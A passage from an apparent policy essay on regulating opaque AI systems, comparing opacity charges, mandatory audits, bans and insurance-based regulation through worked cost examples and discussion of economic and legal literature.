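| Banks still closed under the limit | 2 | 2 |
| Total cost of opening under the charge | $36m | $20m |
| Total cost of opening under the limit | $36m | $72m |

The charge is better if each closed system adds $8.5 million a year of expected harm, whatever the other banks do. When audits are expensive, the limit makes four more banks open their systems, which costs $52 million and prevents only $34 million of harm. But if having more than two closed systems also creates a 2% chance each year of a $10 billion collapse of the payment network, the limit prevents another $200 million of expected harm and is clearly better.

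*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) restates a general rule from 1974 that a regulator should use a price when the marginal benefit of control has a flatter slope than the marginal cost, and a quantity limit when it has a steeper one. For AI, this means a charge on opacity if checking one more system is worth about the same however many are still opaque, and a limit if the value of that check rises sharply once the number of opaque systems passes some point.

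Doubt about the size of the harm doesn't affect the choice between a charge and a rule, as Bourany (2023) points out in *Price vs Quantity*, a set of lecture slides. A regulator that underestimates the harm will make either policy too lenient by the same amount. So uncertainty about what an opaque system might do can justify a stricter policy, but it isn't by itself a reason to prefer a ban to a high charge.

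However, the result assumes that a firm's cost of opening up is unrelated to how harmful its system is. That is probably wrong for opacity, because a bank that suspects a dangerous flaw has more to lose from an audit and so is more likely to pay the charge. The six banks that stay closed would then include some of the worst systems, which is a good argument for a duty to open up.

Kaplow and Shavell object that the case for limits assumes the charge stays the same as harm grows. They argue that a charge is better if it can vary with the harm, or if the regulator can adjust it after learning more. In the example, the regulator could charge every closed bank $100 million a year if there were more than two. Only two would then stay closed, even if audits were expensive. Insurers can also revise their prices each year. But someone has to know that the danger starts at the third bank, and that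 is hard to learn when the systems are opaque.

### Mistaken refunds and irreversible disasters

A charge works well for the refund agent's ordinary mistakes. Each costs about $2,000, the shop can usually put it right, and the thousandth closed agent adds about as much harm as the tenth. If the charge is wrong, a year of claims is enough to reveal the error. Requiring a $400,000 audit would be wasteful for a developer with 20 shops, because that is more than three times the cost of all the small mistakes its agent makes in a year. Requiring logs is cheaper and more useful, since the charge depends on reliable records of losses.

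A charge can suit harms that build up slowly, even when they are hard to reverse. Newell and Pizer found in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* that for greenhouse gases, a price produces several times the expected net benefits of a quantity limit. A year's emissions add little to what is already in the atmosphere, so getting one year's amount slightly wrong does limited damage. The same might be true of small errors that AI agents gradually add to business records.

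Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people, as an AI-assisted pandemic could. Even a well-insured developer would be unable to pay the damages. A charge collected in advance avoids that problem, but nobody knows how large it should be.

Suppose a model is worth $5 billion a year to society but could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. A ban is worthwhile if the yearly chance of the disaster is above 0.5%, so the regulator only has to judge whether the chance exceeds that figure. To set a charge equal to the expected harm, it would have to estimate the chance itself, because a 0.1% chance implies a charge of $1 billion a year and a 1% chance implies $10 billion. The first judgement is easier, though still hard. For this kind of harm, a ban until independent tests rule out the most dangerous abilities therefore seems better than a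 charge, although it will sometimes keep a safe model off the market.

A regulator can also combine a rule with a charge. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, observed that pollution taxes had rarely been feasible because nobody could measure the damage from each extra unit. They proposed starting from standards, which they admitted were somewhat arbitrary. An AI regulator could decide that 90% of agents that handle money should be independently tested each year, and raise the charge until they were. It wouldn't need to know how much harm the tests prevented, and the developers that found testing cheapest would do most of it. This would work well for mistaken refunds but badly for a pandemic, because the untested 10% might include the agent that caused it.

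### Can insurers do the regulating?

If insurers set the charge, their cover could make developers more careless, because developers have less reason to avoid losses that an insurer will pay for. This problem is called moral hazard. Trout's December 2025 paper on regulation by insurance argues that insurance can still reduce harm, but only if firms are already taking too little care for some reason that insurers could correct. Insurers must also do enough, through prices, inspections and policy conditions, to outweigh the moral hazard.

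Trout thinks the most advanced AI developers easily pass the first step. They are racing for market share, and preventing a rare disaster wins few customers. Safety research has large upfront costs, and competitors can copy the results. One developer's accident could damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, but each developer would rather let the others pay to prevent it. Many founders are also overconfident, and the developer that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurer that covers several developers doesn't care which one wins, and it benefits when safety research helps them all.

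He is less optimistic about small, frequent faults, because customers already notice and punish them. The pollution insurance studies he reviews fit this pattern. Insurance sometimes worsened frequent, minor pollution or helped only slightly, but it appeared to reduce harm from disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks.

Trout expects insurance to help most with rare disasters, but prices work best for small, frequent harms. The explanation is probably that insurers control rare disasters mainly by inspecting customers, setting conditions and refusing cover. These are private rules, so his argument supports using insurers as inspectors more than it supports charging for opacity.

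The second step is harder to pass. Trout doesn't expect insurers to offer enough cover voluntarily. Based on conversations with them, he thinks a few might cover an AI catastrophe up to a few hundred million dollars, for a premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. His scheme would require each of the few most advanced developers to carry about $2 billion or more of cover. He thinks requiring everyone to buy cover with low limits would achieve little.

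Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, doubt that insurers would do much to make AI safer, because cyber insurers did little to improve computer security. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the cyber insurance market grow, in the hope that insurers would learn which protections worked and give discounts for them. But most insurers priced cover by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saw little change in its premium.

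Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, say many cyber insurers kept using questionnaires partly to avoid upsetting clients, who could go to a rival with an easier assessment. Lawyers were also wary of creating evidence, so insurers sometimes didn't know which protections had been in place when an attack happened. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 then surprised insurers, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

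Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder to assess, apart from cases such as self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and may be frequent enough to count. They want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests early, instead of waiting for insurers.

Trout replies that cyber insurers priced their total losses fairly well. They paid out only 32.4% of premiums in 2017, even though the NotPetya attack that year caused roughly $3 billion of insured losses. He accepts that this shows little about how accurately they priced individual customers, but argues that even crude premiums make developers pay now for the risk of future disasters. If the premium depends on how widely a developer deploys its models, a developer that expands rapidly pays more right away.

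That is a good defence of insurance as a way to slow AI, but it does little to support a charge on opacity. Suppose an open and a closed developer of the same size each pay $10 million a year. If both double their deployment, both pay $20 million. The increase gives them a reason to grow more slowly, but no reason to let auditors in. Trout adds that insurers can make specific safeguards a condition of cover, but such a condition is again a private rule.

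An insurer could even prefer developers to stay opaque. Trout warns that when courts judge carelessness by comparing a firm with its industry, a single insurer covering the whole industry gains from keeping standards low. If no developer admits auditors, a court will find it hard to call any of them careless for refusing. This is another reason for his proposal to make developers liable even when they were careful.

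Both sides support disclosure laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and a charge would work better with such laws in place. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025) on a draft report for California's government argue that insurance without liability won't make companies bear the costs they cause. An insurer would therefore have little reason to charge a developer for opacity if poor records protect that developer from claims.

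### Who would pay?

A charge usually burdens small developers less than a duty to be audited. Suppose the surcharge on a closed refund agent is $5,000 a year for each shop that uses it, and an audit costs $400,000. A developer with 20 shops would pay the $100,000 surcharge and stay closed, while one with more than 80 would save money by having the audit. If the audit were mandatory, it would cost the small developer $20,000 per shop, but a rival with 2,000 shops only $200 per shop. Applying the duty only to developers with at least 80 shops would protect small firms but leave their agents unchecked.

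Small developers would do worse if insurers refused to cover AI catastrophes. Trout expects the largest companies to insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks. Smaller competitors would have to go without cover or pay exorbitant prices. A large developer that insures itself pays any surcharge to its own subsidiary, so the surcharge has almost no effect.

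Even a surcharge that goes to an outside insurer may be too small to matter to a large company. A surcharge of $50 million a year is only 0.25% of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion. If secrecy protects trade secrets worth $500 million a year, the developer will pay the surcharge and treat it as a fee for staying closed. That may be the right outcome if the charge covers the extra harm, but it is a bad one if the charge is far below the harm or if the secrecy is valuable because it hides a flaw. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a disaster. If he is right, large developers need a duty that they can't pay to avoid.

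Deployers have the opposite problem, because they may pay for opacity they can't reduce. CSIS reports that suppliers' contracts cap their own liability, which leaves deployers with the rest of the risk. If 2,000 shops each pay a $5,000 annual surcharge for using the same closed agent, the total is $10 million a year, 25 times the cost of the audit. No single shop would buy the audit, and the developer might refuse to allow it.

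If shops can easily switch to an open agent, the developer of a closed one will soon want the audit, but if every good agent is closed, the shops will just pay the charge. It would be fairer to require the developer to give access, and to charge shops only for what they control, such as their logs and the agent's permissions. Insurers would also need to know which model each shop uses, and CSIS says they currently can't see this.

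Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are hard to fit into all three policies. They are easier to examine than closed models, since outsiders can test them without permission and retrain copies to look for hidden abilities. A shop that runs its own copy also knows that the developer can't change it. But the model's workings are still uninterpretable, and an audit of the original is weak evidence about a version that a shop has modified. People can also remove the safeguards, but this makes the model more dangerous, not more opaque, so it shouldn't count towards an opacity charge.

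It is also unclear who should pay. The developer may earn nothing from the model and not know who uses it. An insurer can charge the shops, but each shop would rather wait for someone else to pay for an audit that helps them all. A post on the Institute for Law & AI's blog argues similarly that liability alone won't fund enough safety research, because others share the benefit. An insurer that covered many of the shops could reasonably pay for the audit itself. A ban could stop banks and shops from using an unverified open-weight model, but it couldn't recall the copies.

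### When every buyer chooses the same model

A discount for well-documented models could push most buyers towards the same one. Suppose 1,000 shops with the same insurer are split equally among five models. Each model has an independent 1% chance a year of a bad update that costs every shop using it $100,000. The insurer expects to pay $1 million a year and holds enough capital for a one-in-200-year loss, which is $20 million. At an 8% cost of capital, the capital above expected losses costs about $1,500 per shop a year.

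If every shop switches to the best-documented model, the expected loss is still $1 million, but the one-in-200-year loss rises to $100 million, and the cost of capital rises to about $7,900 per shop. A $3,000 discount for good documentation would therefore leave everyone worse off once all the shops had switched. But no shop would have a reason to keep its current model unless its premium depended on its model's share of customers.

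Good test results don't remove this danger. If they showed that the chance of a bad update was only 0.4%, the loss would fall outside the one-in-200-year limit, and the insurer might hold no capital for it, even though the $100 million failure could still happen.

A ban could concentrate the market even faster. If only one model passed the regulator's tests, every shop would have to use it or give up AI agents. A duty of access is better here, because several models can meet it even if auditors understand some of them less well.

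### When insurers leave

A charge can turn into a ban after a disaster. Insurers lost $32.5 billion from the attacks of September 11, 2001, and quickly limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Trout says major construction projects and commercial aviation stopped, because bank loans often required the cover. His case studies suggest that insurers price dangers reasonably well once they have considered them, but can suffer ruinous losses from dangers they haven't.

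After an AI disaster, insurers might stop covering all AI agents, including those whose developers had given auditors full access. Those developers would have paid for openness and still lost their cover. CSIS describes the current spread of AI exclusions as regulation by withdrawal. It cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses by April 2026.

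The US government brought terrorism insurance back by sharing the risk. Carpenter and colleagues explain that certain insurers must offer the cover and pay the first part of claims. The government pays most of the losses above a threshold. If total losses are low enough, it recovers some or all of the money through surcharges on later premiums. It could share AI risk in the same way, but guarantee cover only for systems that give auditors access. Openness would then be most valuable after a disaster, when cover was hardest to find. But if only a few models qualified, the guarantee would push even more buyers towards them.
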